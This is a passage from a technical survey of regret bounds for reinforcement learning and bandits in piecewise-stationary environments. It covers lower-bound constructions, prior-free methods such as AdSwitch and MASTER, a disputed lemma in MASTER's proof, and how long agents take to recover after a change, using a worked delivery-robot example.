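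In the two-action example, UCRL2 loses about 29,500 after the favourite action's reward drops by 0.6, but only because it pools old and new data. An agent that used only the new rewards would detect such a drop almost at once.

### Joining hard cases

To turn this calculation into a proof, we can join L copies of the hard MDP that Jaksch and colleagues built for the case where the MDP doesn't change. In that MDP, one action in one of many poor states has a slightly better chance of reaching a rich state. At each change point, we pick this good action again at random. Neither what the agent learned in earlier segments nor knowing the change points then helps it find the new good action.

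Jaksch and colleagues prove that the expected regret over n steps is at least 0.015·√(DSAn) from any starting state, so it doesn't matter where the agent is when a segment begins. With L segments of n = T/L steps each, the total is at least

L · 0.015·√(DSA·T/L) = 0.015·√(DSALT).

The conditions of the original theorem must hold in every segment, so each segment must last at least DSA steps, which is 2,000 for S = A = 10 and D = 20. With segments of 100,000 steps, the lower bound on regret is 212 per segment, or about 2,100 over the whole run. If we ignore constants, the good action raises the chance of reaching the rich state only from 0.2 to about 0.207.

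Similar conditions appear in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Piecewise-Stationary Cascading Bandits* (2019), which studies an agent that shows users ranked lists chosen from K items. In its hard case, a different item, picked at random, becomes the most attractive at each change. The regret is then at least of order √(KLT) if K is at least 3 and T is at least about 3.5·L·(K − 1)²/K. When K is large, the condition on T means that segments must last at least about 3.5 steps per item on average.

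The oracle version of UCRL2 has a bound of order DS√(LAT), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(DS), the same gap as when the MDP never changes. With scheduled restarts, the bound also has a worse dependence on T and L. In the numerical case, this dependence alone adds a factor of 6.8, and the lower bound does not rule out an algorithm that removes it.

### Episodic problems

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove what they believe are the first such lower bounds for piecewise-stationary episodic MDPs. With T episodes of H steps and N = L − 1 changes, the regret of any algorithm is, in the worst case, at least of order

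√(SAH³·N·T) for MDPs with S states and A actions,

d·√(H³·N·T) for linear MDPs with d features.

In the hard case for the first bound, each episode starts in a waiting state. The agent chooses when to leave it and then moves down a tree in which each action leads to a different branch. At the bottom, a last action sends it to a good state or a bad one, where it stays until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only from a fixed step onward, so leaving early brings no extra reward.

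Almost every combination of leaving time, final branch and last action leads to the good state with probability 1/2, but one reference combination does so with probability 1/2 + ε. Each segment has two versions, and in the second, another combination has probability 1/2 + 2ε. Gerogiannis and colleagues choose this other combination to be the one the algorithm is expected to try least often in the first version. An algorithm that mostly uses the reference combination then does badly in the second version, and one that mostly tries other combinations does badly in the first. The two versions of each segment give 2^L possible MDPs, and the bound holds for the average regret over all of them.

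For example, with S = 10, A = 2 and H = 9, the tree has four branch ends and the agent can leave at three times, which gives 24 combinations with the two actions. In a segment of 10,000 episodes, the algorithm tries the least-used combination at most about 435 times on average. The proof sets ε to 0.017, so the algorithm has to distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.534. In 435 tries, chance alone typically shifts the observed frequency by 0.024.

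The number of combinations is of order SAH, so for n episodes per segment the proof can use an ε of order √(SAH/n). A wrong choice lowers the expected reward by ε on each of roughly H/3 rewarded steps, which gives a regret of order H·√(SAHn) per segment. Summing over the L segments gives √(SAH³LT), the same order as the bound with N. Only the transition probabilities change, not the rewards.

The construction needs at least two actions, enough states to fill a complete tree (at least six), and episodes at least three times as long as the tree's depth. If segments are much shorter than SAH episodes, ε reaches its maximum of 1/4 and the bound becomes linear in T, of order HT.

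In the linear case, the agent moves along a row of states that give no reward. At each step it has a chance of about 1/H of jumping to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode. An action is a list of d − 2 plus and minus signs. Each sign that matches a hidden one slightly raises the chance of a jump, and each mismatch lowers it. The hidden signs differ from step to step and from segment to segment, so the agent has to learn (d − 2)·H of them after every change. With d = 12, H = 10 and 10,000 episodes per segment, each sign changes the chance of a jump, which is about 0.1, by less than 0.0006. The proof requires d ≥ 5, H ≥ 4 and at least (d − 2)²H/2 episodes per segment, or 500 in this example.

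No earlier algorithm matches these bounds. Even if its analysis were correct, MASTER's rate would be too high by a factor of H in the first case and √(dH) in the second. DARLING, the algorithm that Gerogiannis and colleagues propose, restarts when it detects a change. It matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors under additional assumptions, including that segments are long enough.

### Why bounds for drifting worlds were not enough

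Lower bounds in terms of the variation budget V already existed, but Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that neither the setting with a limited V nor the one with a limited number of changes contains the other. An MDP can have a large V with only a few changes, or a small V even if it changes at every step.

*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves such a bound for linear bandits by dividing the run into blocks and starting a new fixed problem in each. Shorter blocks give more total regret, but they also use more of the budget, because there are more changes and each has to be larger. The shortest blocks the budget allows have length of order (T/V)^(2/3), ignoring the number of features.

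With the robot's budget of V = 18 and a million steps, this gives about 690 blocks of 1,456 steps. The resulting bound, of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), or about 26,000, is for a world with hundreds of modest changes. It does not apply to worlds with ten segments, even if their total variation is also 18.

The construction can still be used for a fixed number of segments. If V is L^(3/2)/√T, or about 0.03 in the numerical case, the same formula gives L blocks, and V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) equals √(LT). *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies agents whose objective depends on the spread of their total reward as well as its average, first derives a bound in terms of the number of segments L and then substitutes the largest L that the budget allows.

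*Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) joins fixed problems in a similar way, but limits their number according to how much the benchmark policy changes. Joining segments was therefore already well established when the newer work applied it to ordinary episodic MDPs with a fixed number of changes.

### The price of calm

The bounds so far hold even for an agent that knows the change points. An agent that doesn't know them can also miss even a very large improvement in an action it rarely tries.

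In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (2011), the published version of their 2008 paper, Garivier and Moulines prove the trade-off mentioned earlier. Under mild conditions, if an algorithm has regret R(T) in a bandit that never changes, its regret is at least of order T/R(T) in some version of that bandit with two changes.

An algorithm with logarithmic regret in a stationary environment therefore can't adapt quickly in every changing one. The two regrets are equal at about √T, so no algorithm can keep both below the order of √T. In the usual proof of a √T lower bound, the difference between the arms shrinks as T grows. Garivier and Moulines get the same rate with fixed differences, because even a large change is hard to detect in an arm that the algorithm rarely tries.

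Zhang determined the exact shape of this trade-off, up to constants, for a simple family of bandits in 2026. One arm always pays 1/2 and the others pay 1/2 − g, until at most one of them rises to 1/2 + g. The rewards have no noise, so a single try is enough to reveal the improvement. If an algorithm's regret in the calm world may be at most r, the lowest worst-case regret it can guarantee when one arm improves is of order

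g·√((A − 1)T) + g²(A − 1)T / (r + g(A − 1)),

or gT if that is smaller. For two arms, g = 0.25 and a million steps, the formula gives the following values, without constants.

| Regret allowed in the calm world | Average steps between probes | Regret if the other arm improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never probes | 250,000 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 6,300 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 870 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 500 |

A simple policy achieves these rates by trying the other arm at random with a small fixed probability and switching for good once that arm gives the higher reward. Probing more than once in 1,000 steps doesn't help in the worst case, because the extra probes add more regret than they prevent. Zhang also shows that the trade-off has the same form if the improvement is temporary.

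The delivery robot faces a similar choice while the bridge is closed. A failed crossing takes two steps, in which the robot could have earned 0.5 on the road. If it tries the bridge every w steps, it loses 250,000/w to failed crossings over the 500,000 steps with the bridge closed. The bridge reopens four times, and each time the robot loses up to w/12 before it finds out. The total loss is smallest, about 580, at w = 866, compared with 41,667 for a robot that never leaves the road. In a larger MDP, an agent can lose much more per probe, because it may need up to D steps on average to reach the neglected action.

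The trade-off also limits algorithms that are not given the amount of change in advance. An algorithm designed for a world without change can try each noise-free arm once and then stop exploring, for a regret of at most A. If an algorithm is given only that the total variation is at most 1/2, the best possible regret is of order √(AT). Suppose an algorithm without either piece of information stays within a factor C of both regrets. Its regret without change is then at most C·A, so by the trade-off its regret after a change is at least of order T/C. This regret can be at most C·√(AT), so C is at least of order (T/A)^(1/4). Zhang's proof gives a constant of 1/128, so the result rules nothing out until there are about 270 million steps per arm.

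Popular algorithms can do much worse than the trade-off requires. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that UCB can have linear regret after a single change. In their example, two arms give no reward at first, so UCB tries them equally often. Then one arm starts to give a reward of 1 and the other a small reward. If UCB happens to try the arm with the small reward first, that arm's index rises above the other's and stays there.

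In a run of a million steps, both arms can give no reward for the first 30,000 steps and then give rewards of 1 and 0.043 per step. With probability 1/2, UCB takes the worse arm for the remaining 970,000 steps, so its expected regret is at least 464,000. The general bound for UCB from the trade-off is only of order T/log T, or about 72,000. Mendelson and Tadmor also show that an agent that takes a random action with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes the action with the best average reward so far, can have a regret of at least T/8 after one change, whatever that probability is.

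Restarts avoid this kind of lock-in but can increase regret when the environment never changes. Mendelson and Tadmor show that any algorithm that divides its run into d equal blocks and restarts in each has regret of at least (1/20)·√(AdT) on some bandit that never changes. For two arms and the 464 blocks from the numerical case, this lower bound is about 1,500, compared with 71 for a single block.

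All these results assume that when one action improves, the agent sees no sign of it while taking other actions. Zhang notes that ADR-bandit, an algorithm from 2024, keeps logarithmic regret between changes and still adapts to them, but only if they affect all arms together. Jaksch and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Yu and Mannor in which the agent also observes past rewards of arms it did not choose, and the regret is of order L·log T, or about 140 in the numerical case. A sign at the robot's home showing whether the bridge is open would have a similar effect.

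### Segments of fixed length

If segments have a fixed length n, the number of segments grows with the run, as L = T/n. The lower bound √(LT) then becomes T/√n, so the regret per step stays at about 1/√n however long the agent runs. For n = 100,000, this is about 0.003. With the constants from the theorem of Jaksch and colleagues, the floor is

0.015·√(DSA/n)

per step, or 0.0021 for the MDP with ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 20. An agent in such a world loses at least 2,100 over a million steps and 2.1 million over a billion. A better algorithm cannot remove this loss, because in the hard case the agent has to search for the good action again after every change.

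For bandits, Garivier and Moulines show that an agent can come close to this floor if the differences between arms don't shrink over time. With one change every n steps on average, a sliding window of about 2·√(n·log n) steps keeps the regret per step at order √(log n / n). For n = 100,000, the window is about 2,100 steps and the rate is 0.011, leaving out constants that grow with the inverse square of the smallest difference between arms. Because of these constants, the guarantee is of no use if the differences may be arbitrarily small.

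An agent that restarts on a schedule loses about n^(-1/3) per step, or 0.022 for segments of 100,000 steps. Segments have to be eight times as long to halve this rate, and four times as long to halve the lower bound. If segments are shorter than DSA steps, the agent may not have time to try every action in every state before the next change, and the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues no longer applies. A robot that always takes the bridge loses 0.125 per step, about 40 times the rate 1/√n for segments of 100,000 steps.

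## Adapting when the number of changes is unknown

The best restart schedule or window length depends on the number of segments L or the variation budget V, and a designer rarely knows either. A prior-free algorithm does not need to know the number, size or timing of the changes. Such algorithms reach the oracle's regret rate of √(LT) for bandits, but the most general claim of this kind for MDPs is in dispute.

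### Checking for changes of every size

*Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) introduced AdSwitch, the first algorithm for bandits with any number of arms to achieve regret of order √(ALT), up to logarithmic factors, without needing L as an input. AdSwitch mostly uses the arms that look best, checks the others from time to time, and restarts when it detects a change.

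The agent doesn't know in advance how large a change to look for, and a change of size ε takes about 1/ε² tries to detect. AdSwitch, described in *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information* (Auer, Chen and colleagues, 2019), therefore runs separate checks for different sizes. At every step, the agent starts a check for size ε on an arm that looks worse than the best one with a probability proportional to ε. It skips sizes well below the arm's estimated gap to the best arm, because an improvement that small could not make the arm the best.

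A short calculation shows why this works. Let qε be the probability of starting a check for size ε at a given step. Each try in the check loses at most about ε, because the agent only looks for changes at least as large as the arm's gap. The whole check therefore loses at most about 1/ε, and checks of this size lose about q per step on average, whatever ε is. If the arm does improve by ε, the next check starts after about 1/(qε) steps. The agent loses at most ε on each of them, or 1/q in total. The regret from checks and delays over the run is then about

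qT + L/q,

which is smallest at q = √(L/T), where it equals 2√(LT). Covering all the sizes adds only logarithmic factors.

This choice of q depends on L, but the agent can instead use the number of segments it has detected so far. The delays then add at most √(T/1) + √(T/2) + … + √(T/L) to the regret, which is less than 2√(LT).

If the alternative in the two-action example improves from 0.5 to 1 at step 200,000, UCRL2 never detects the change and loses 160,000 in reward. An agent with q = 0.001 starts a check for a change of 0.5 about every 2,000 steps. It would lose about 400 before the next check, which needs about four tries. If nothing ever changes, the agent still loses up to about √T, or 1,000, on checks for each size of change. This is consistent with the trade-off that Garivier and Moulines proved.

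Among the arms that may be the best or have an unfinished check, AdSwitch always picks the one it tried least recently. The tries in a check come close together, so they mostly fall within the same segment.

Auer and colleagues report that AdSwitch also achieves the rate V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T without modification. They compare it with Ada-ILTCB+, an algorithm for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information, such as a user's profile, before it chooses an arm. The regret of Ada-ILTCB+ is measured against the best policy in a given set and grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. For random stretches of time, the algorithm returns to an earlier, more exploratory way of choosing arms, which provides data on all the policies at once. It achieves both rates without knowing L or V. An earlier algorithm for this setting, which also needed no prior knowledge of the changes,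 had a rate of L^(1/4)·T^(3/4). In the numerical case, that is 56,000, compared with 3,160 for √(LT).

Even √(LT) can be pessimistic, because L includes changes that don't affect which arm is best. In *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, Suk and Kpotufe (2021) count only significant shifts, roughly those where the best arm changes and the difference in reward adds up to a large amount over time. Their procedure needs no prior knowledge of the changes, and its regret rate is at least as good as √(ST), where S is the number of times the best arm switches. A small cut in the robot's payment per parcel would raise L but not S.

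These methods do not carry over easily to MDPs. Treating every policy as an arm creates too many arms. An MDP with ten states and ten actions has 10¹⁰ stationary policies, which puts √(ALT) far above T. Wei and Luo add that the best prior-free bandit algorithms sample from a carefully controlled distribution over arms or policies. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually follow a single optimistic policy instead.

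### Tuning the window during the run

Cheung and colleagues let the agent find a good window length by trial and error. Their method, Bandit-over-Reinforcement-Learning (BORL), divides the run into blocks of order √T steps. At the start of each block, a bandit algorithm picks a window length and an amount of confidence widening from a short list. Their sliding-window algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, runs with these settings until the block ends, and the bandit algorithm uses the block's total reward as feedback on its choice.

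The bandit algorithm gets little of this feedback, since a million steps contain only about 1,000 blocks and each block gives it one observation. Its regret from choosing among a few settings is about √1,000, or 32, times the maximum reward per block of 1,000, which comes to about 32,000. In general, T steps contain about √T blocks, each with a reward of up to √T, so the regret from tuning is of order √T·T^(1/4) = T^(3/4).

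Cheung and colleagues state that BORL keeps the rate that SWUCRL2-CW achieves with known budgets, V^(1/4)·T^(3/4), while Wei and Luo list an additional T^(3/4) term. The two rates agree up to a constant factor if V is at least 1, because the additional term is then no larger than the first. For the delivery robot, with V = 18, the additional term raises the rate from about 65,000 to 97,000. If the robot's environment never changed, only the T^(3/4) term would remain, which is about 32 times the √T rate of an agent that never forgets.

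The same technique can tune other algorithms. Auer and colleagues note that its bandit version achieves a regret bound of √(LT) + T^(3/4), even under a stronger definition of regret. The second term is larger until the number of segments, L, exceeds √T, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

### MASTER: copies of different lengths

MASTER, the method of Wei and Luo, avoids this drawback by testing for changes instead of comparing settings. It runs many copies of one learning algorithm, the base algorithm, and restarts them all when the results are inconsistent with an unchanging environment. It works in rounds, each of which is an episode in episodic problems and a single step in continuing ones.

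The base algorithm must produce a forecast f̃_t of the reward at the start of each round t. Let f*_t be the best expected reward that any policy can achieve in round t, R_t the reward the agent receives, and v the total change since the copy started. As long as v is at most ρ(t), the forecasts must very probably satisfy

f̃_t ≥ min over τ ≤ t of f*_τ − v

(1/t)·Σ (f̃_τ − R_τ) ≤ ρ(t) + v, summed over τ = 1, …, t.

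Here ρ(t) limits the average regret after t rounds. It must not increase with t, must be at least 1/√t, and typically shrinks like 1/√t. When the world doesn't change, v is zero, so the forecast is never below the best achievable reward, and on average it exceeds the actual reward by at most ρ(t). The proof for UCRL2 uses much the same two facts. According to Wei and Luo, every upper-confidence-bound algorithm they know of meets the requirement.

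The regret splits into two sums:

Σ (f*_t − R_t) = Σ (f*_t − f̃_t) + Σ (f̃_t − R_t).

The agent can calculate the second sum from its own forecasts and rewards, but not the first, which grows when a policy it rarely tries becomes the best one. An old copy is unlikely to try that policy again, but a new copy has no data and so explores everything. MASTER therefore starts new copies at random times.

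It works in blocks of 2^n rounds. For each length 2^m up to 2^n, it divides the block into intervals of that length and schedules a copy in each interval with probability ρ(2^n)/ρ(2^m). One copy always covers the whole block. If ρ(t) = 1/√t, a block of 2²⁰ rounds (about a million) has copies of these lengths, among others.

| Length of copy | Possible starts | Probability at each | Expected number | Detectable change, 1/√length |
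|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 1/16 | 16 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 1/64 | 64 | 0.06 |

A copy that runs for k rounds has regret of about √k, so the four copies of length 65,536 together add about 4·256 = 1,024, and the 64 copies of length 256 also add about 64·16 = 1,024. The copies of each length together add about √(2^n), and there are only n + 1 lengths, so the extra copies raise the regret by no more than a logarithmic factor. As in AdSwitch, short, frequent checks are used to detect large changes and long, rare ones to detect small changes.

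When several copies cover the same round, MASTER follows only the shortest, and only that copy learns from the result. The longer ones pause and later resume with the data they had. Short copies have priority because they are meant to detect large changes, which add the most regret when missed. If a short copy had to wait for a longer one, the agent might keep missing a large improvement until the longer copy finished.

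### Two tests for a change

MASTER records the lowest forecast since the block began, U_t. In a fixed world, this is very probably still at least as high as the best achievable reward. After each round, MASTER applies two tests, which use an enlarged version of ρ:

ρ̂(t) = 6·(log₂T + 1)·log(T/δ)·ρ(t).

Test 1 applies when a copy of length 2^m ends. It fires if the average reward over the interval scheduled for that copy is at least U_t + 9ρ̂(2^m), because no policy should earn that much in an MDP that doesn't change. Test 2 fires if the forecasts since the start of the block exceed the rewards by at least 3ρ̂(k) on average, where k is the number of rounds so far. If either test fires, MASTER deletes all the copies and starts again with a block of one round. Otherwise, each new block is twice as long as the last.

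The robot needs both tests. If the bridge closes while the robot is using it, the forecast stays near 1/3 while the rewards drop to zero, and Test 2 checks for this kind of gap. If the bridge reopens while the robot is using the road, the forecasts and rewards still agree at about 1/4. A new copy may then try the bridge and earn 1/3, which Test 1 compares with the old forecast.

Wei and Luo show that neither test is likely to fire while the total change since the last restart is small compared with the regret rate ρ. MASTER therefore very probably starts from the beginning at most L times. Within each stretch between restarts, the tests keep both sums small. Adding up the stretches with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the claimed rate, up to logarithms:

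min( √(LT), V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T ).

MASTER achieves the smaller of the two rates without being given L or V. That rate is √(LT) for the robot's ten segments and the rate based on V for the thousand tiny drops from the table of variation budgets. At the time, restart and window methods had reached only L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) in MDPs, even when they were given L.

### Why average reward requires more information

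In the episodic setting, the known episode length H sets the scale for ρ and the test thresholds. In the average-reward setting, the diameter sets this scale, but the agent doesn't know the diameter.

The base algorithm for this setting, UCRL-ACW, uses a guess D̄ for the largest diameter. Like SWUCRL2-CW, it widens the confidence intervals for the transitions by an amount η, but it resets η to 1/T each time it computes a policy and doubles it until the values of any two states differ by at most 2D̄. It adds up the widening it has used and signals a restart if the total after t steps exceeds 4S√(At·log(SAT/δ)).

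If D̄ is too small, UCRL-ACW may need a lot of widening even when the MDP does not change, and it may then restart repeatedly for no reason. If D̄ is too large, the tests become less sensitive and the regret bound grows. With the correct diameter, the claimed regret is of order D·S·√(ALT), as it is for the oracle version of UCRL2.

A designer who knows L can find a suitable D̄ by doubling. The agent starts with D̄ = 1 and counts its restarts. If D̄ is large enough, the agent very probably restarts at most L times, so if the count exceeds L, D̄ is probably too small and the agent doubles it. A designer who knows V can use the same method, but the limit on the count is then 1 + 3·(V²T/(S²A))^(1/3). For the robot, this limit is about 560, compared with 10 when L is known.

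When the agent doesn't know L, V or the diameter, it cannot tell whether frequent restarts come from a changing environment or from a poor guess. Wei and Luo then use BORL to choose the settings, which adds the term of order T^(3/4). They leave open whether an algorithm can achieve the optimal rate without knowing any of the three.

In the average-reward setting, a paused copy may also resume in a different state from the one where it stopped. Each such mismatch can add regret of order D̄, but the schedule has few enough copies that the total stays within the bound.

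### Thresholds too high to cross

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated how long a run must be before MASTER's tests can fire at all. Rewards and forecasts lie between 0 and 1, so the differences in the tests cannot exceed 1. Because ρ(t) is at least 1/√t, the threshold of Test 1 is at least

54·(log₂T + 1)·log(T/δ)/√T.

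For a million rounds, this is more than 15. It falls to 1 only when T reaches about 1.24 billion.

Gerogiannis and colleagues state this limit for both tests. But the threshold of Test 2 has a factor of 3 where Test 1 has 9, and their lemma gives Test 2 a limit of only about 80 million rounds. Test 2 could fire that early only if the forecasts were 1 and the rewards were 0 throughout the block. If the forecasts exceed the rewards by at most 1/3, as when the bridge closes and the robot still forecasts its usual reward, the limit for Test 2 is also 1.24 billion rounds.

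In practice, the limits are higher. If the differences in the tests never exceed 0.1, Test 1 cannot fire before about 313 billion rounds. The reopened bridge is worth only 1/12, or about 0.083. For a two-armed bandit with the ρ that Wei and Luo propose, the 2024 paper gives a limit of at least 143 billion rounds. Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) calculate that MASTER would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes in the simplest of their tabular experiments, which would take more than 450,000 years at a million episodes per second.

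If the tests never fire, MASTER becomes a method with random restarts. Short copies still explore, but MASTER discards what they learn when they end, and the longer copies resume with outdated data.

The 2024 paper also evaluates the regret bound with its constants. The bound is at least

24·(log₂T + 1)·log(T)·√T·(1 + 15·log T),

which exceeds T until T is about 4 × 10¹⁴. For a million rounds, it is more than 1.4 billion. This part of the criticism applies to much of the field, since the bound for scheduled restarts also needs trillions of steps to become informative, even in a small MDP. The result about the tests is more damaging because it concerns how the algorithm behaves, whereas loose constants in a proof may hide good performance. A designer could lower the thresholds, but the proof would then no longer rule out frequent false alarms, meaning restarts when nothing has changed.

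Wei and Luo published no experiments with MASTER. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested it in 2024 on piecewise-stationary bandits, the simplest case it covers, and reported that its behaviour matched their analysis. MASTER consistently performed worse than methods that restart when a standard statistical test detects a change. These methods also beat a baseline that restarts at random and uses prior knowledge of the changes.

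In the 2026 experiments, MASTER earned less reward than DARLING, the group's own detection method, on all ten benchmarks. The runs lasted 50,000 episodes, which is far too short for MASTER's tests to trigger. The comparison therefore shows how MASTER performs when it cannot detect changes, and a user would get the same performance in a run of that length.

### The disputed step in the proof

The second criticism is that the regret bound may not be true. In 2026, Gerogiannis and colleagues reported an error in Wei and Luo's Lemma 17, which bounds the first of the two sums in the regret.

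Suppose that at some point in a segment, the forecast falls below the best achievable reward by at least 12ρ̂(2^m). A copy of length 2^m that starts after this and runs entirely within the segment will very probably trigger Test 1. The lemma has to show that such a copy starts soon. It can start only at every 2^m-th round, and each time it does so with probability

p = ρ(2^n)/ρ(2^m).

The proof treats these possible starts as independent coin tosses, so with high probability the first success comes within about (2/p)·log(T/δ) tosses. This limits how long the forecast can stay too low.

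The proof counts only tosses made while the block is still running. The objection is that the block's length depends on the tosses, because the tosses decide which copies run, and the copies affect whether a test fires. So, given that the block is still running, a toss might not succeed with probability p, and the tosses are not independent. Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that dropping the condition that the block is still running doesn't help, because once the block has ended, new copies follow the schedule of a new block. They doubt there is an easy fix and believe the regret bound could be invalid unless someone proves it in a completely different way.

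The gap seems smaller than this, based on an argument found in neither paper. The block is still running at round t if no test has fired in an earlier round, which depends only on copies that started before t. The toss for a copy starting at t doesn't affect this, so it still succeeds with probability p given everything that happened before round t. The chance of k failures in a row is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, even though earlier tosses decide whether later ones count.

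One real dependence remains, because the count begins at the first round in which the forecast is too low, and that forecast may come from a copy that starts in the same round. The proof could start counting at the next round instead. That would lengthen the delay by at most about 2^m rounds per segment, which affects the constants in the bound but not the rate. If this repair is correct, the theorem still holds. The repair needs an independent check, and until then the bound is best treated as disputed.

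All of MASTER's regret rates for bandits, episodic MDPs and average-reward MDPs depend on Lemma 17, even when the designer knows L, V or the diameter. The analysis of how the copies share their time does not depend on the lemma, nor do the bounds on false alarms and the number of restarts. Test 2 also bounds the second sum in the regret directly.

The dispute matters little for bandits, because AdSwitch and Ada-ILTCB+ reach the same rates with separate proofs. It also doesn't affect scheduled restarts, sliding windows, BORL with SWUCRL2-CW or the lower bounds. The 2024 result about the thresholds holds whether or not the lemma is correct, and is enough to explain MASTER's poor performance in experiments.

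The table compares the prior-free methods and also includes UCRL2 with scheduled restarts. It omits logarithms and all quantities other than L, V and T. In the average-reward rows, the rates that do not depend on the disputed lemma either require knowing L or include a term of order T^(3/4).

| Setting | Method | Rate | What the designer must know | Further assumptions | Depends on the disputed lemma |
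|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | AdSwitch (Auer and colleagues) | √(LT) | Nothing about the changes | None | No |
| Contextual bandits | Ada-ILTCB+ (Auer and colleagues) | Smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T | Nothing about the changes | A given set of policies | No |
| Episodic MDPs | MASTER (Wei and Luo) | Smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T | Nothing about the changes | A suitable base algorithm | Yes |
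| Episodic MDPs | DARLING (Gerogiannis and colleagues) | √(LT) | Nothing about the changes | Long enough segments; random actions reach every state | No |
| Episodic MDPs | Double-Restart Q-UCB (Mao and colleagues) | V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + T^(3/4) | Nothing about the changes | None | No |
| Average-reward MDPs | MASTER | Smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T | The largest diameter | Finite diameter | Yes |
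| Average-reward MDPs | MASTER | √(LT), or V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T | L for the first rate, V for the second | Finite diameter | Yes |
| Average-reward MDPs | MASTER with BORL | The smaller of the same two rates, plus T^(3/4) | Nothing about the changes | Finite diameter | Yes |
| Average-reward MDPs | SWUCRL2-CW with BORL (Cheung and colleagues) | V^(1/4)·T^(3/4) + T^(3/4) | Nothing about the changes | Finite diameter | No |
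| Average-reward MDPs | UCRL2 with scheduled restarts (Jaksch and colleagues) | L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | L | Finite diameter | No |

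## What the bounds say about an agent's reliability after a change

A regret bound is an upper limit on the total reward an agent loses over a run. Anyone who relies on the agent will also want to know how badly it can fail after a change, for how long, and whether the damage can be repaired. The bounds provide only partial answers, and their assumptions matter more for these questions than for total reward.

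### Total loss and the worst moment

In the numerical case, the oracle's rate √(LT) is about 3,160 over a million steps. Spread evenly, this is 0.003 per step, or about 1% of what the delivery robot can earn. But the robot could also reach the same total by delivering nothing for roughly the first 1,000 steps of every segment, or by delivering nothing for 12,640 steps in one segment with the bridge closed and incurring no regret in the others.

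The proofs for scheduled restarts and sliding windows do not rule out such failures because they count the blocks or episodes that a change affects as lost.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, describe the same weakness for episodic MDPs that never change. In drug treatment, a few severe complications and many mild side effects can add up to the same regret. They prove that an algorithm with optimal regret can still make infinitely many serious mistakes if these become rare enough. A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ also doesn't limit regret in the remaining runs. With δ = 0.05, regret may grow linearly in one run in twenty.

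"Unifying PAC and Regret: Uniform PAC Bounds for Episodic Reinforcement Learning" proposes a stricter guarantee, Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of episodes in which the agent's policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, for every ε at once. For the paper's algorithm, UBEV, this number is at most of order (SAH⁴/ε²)·min(1 + εS²A, S), up to logarithmic factors, so the bound allows fewer large shortfalls than small ones. UBEV also converges to an optimal policy with high probability.

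This convergence is a drawback when the environment changes. UBEV's confidence intervals depend only on how often the agent has tried an action, so the interval for an action it has stopped trying never widens. Once UBEV had ruled out the closed bridge, it would never discover that it had reopened. Restarts would solve this, but the guarantee would then cover only the time between a restart and the next change.

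The time an agent takes to recover is a more direct measure. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines it as the number of steps after a change until the agent's performance, averaged over a short window, reaches a chosen fraction α of the best policy's. If the bridge closes after a full segment, a robot that compares plain averages of all its data takes about 33,333 steps to recover, while a frozen policy that always takes the bridge never recovers.

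Whether an agent counts as recovered can depend on the choice of α. A robot that stays on the road after the bridge reopens earns 75% of the best reward, so it counts as recovered immediately with α = 0.7 but never with α = 0.8.

### How long recovery takes

A regret bound implies a weaker kind of recovery time. Suppose the agent restarts UCRL2 exactly at a change point, and the designer will accept an average loss of λ per step. After m steps, the regret since the restart is at most of order DS√(Am), so the average loss per step is at most of order DS√(A/m). This bound falls to λ when m is of order D²S²A/λ².

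Jaksch and colleagues give the exact version. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss is at most λ for every

m ≥ 4·34²·(D²S²A/λ²)·log(34DSA/(δλ)).

For the robot with λ = 0.1, the factor D²S²A/λ² is 80,000, which is 80% of a 100,000-step segment. When the constants and the logarithm are included, with δ = 0.05, the recovery time is 4.6 billion steps.

For a segment of length n, the lowest average loss the bound can guarantee is of order DS√(A/n), which is 0.09 for the robot when n = 100,000. If the bridge opened or closed every 10,000 steps, this would rise to 0.28. The road earns only 0.25 per step, so the bound would guarantee nothing while the bridge was closed. If the time between changes is shorter than the recovery time for a given λ, the guarantee for that λ never takes effect, however long the run.

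A better algorithm could recover faster, but the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues limits how much faster. In some MDPs, every algorithm needs at least order DSA/λ² steps. With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and λ = 0.01, this minimum is 4,500 steps, while UCRL2's guarantee for an MDP of that size starts after about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ steps. The theory shows how recovery time grows with the size of the problem, but the range between these two figures is too wide for a designer to plan with.

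The agent's average loss since the restart also differs from its current loss. If regret grows like √m, the current loss per step is half the average, so it falls to λ in a quarter of the time the average takes. But a low average does not rule out later failures. If the bridge stays closed for a long time and the robot's average loss after 80,000 steps is 0.05, the robot could then stop delivering for 26,667 steps before the average rose above 0.1. Dann and colleagues remark that the result of Jaksch and colleagues only superficially resembles a limit on the number of mistakes.

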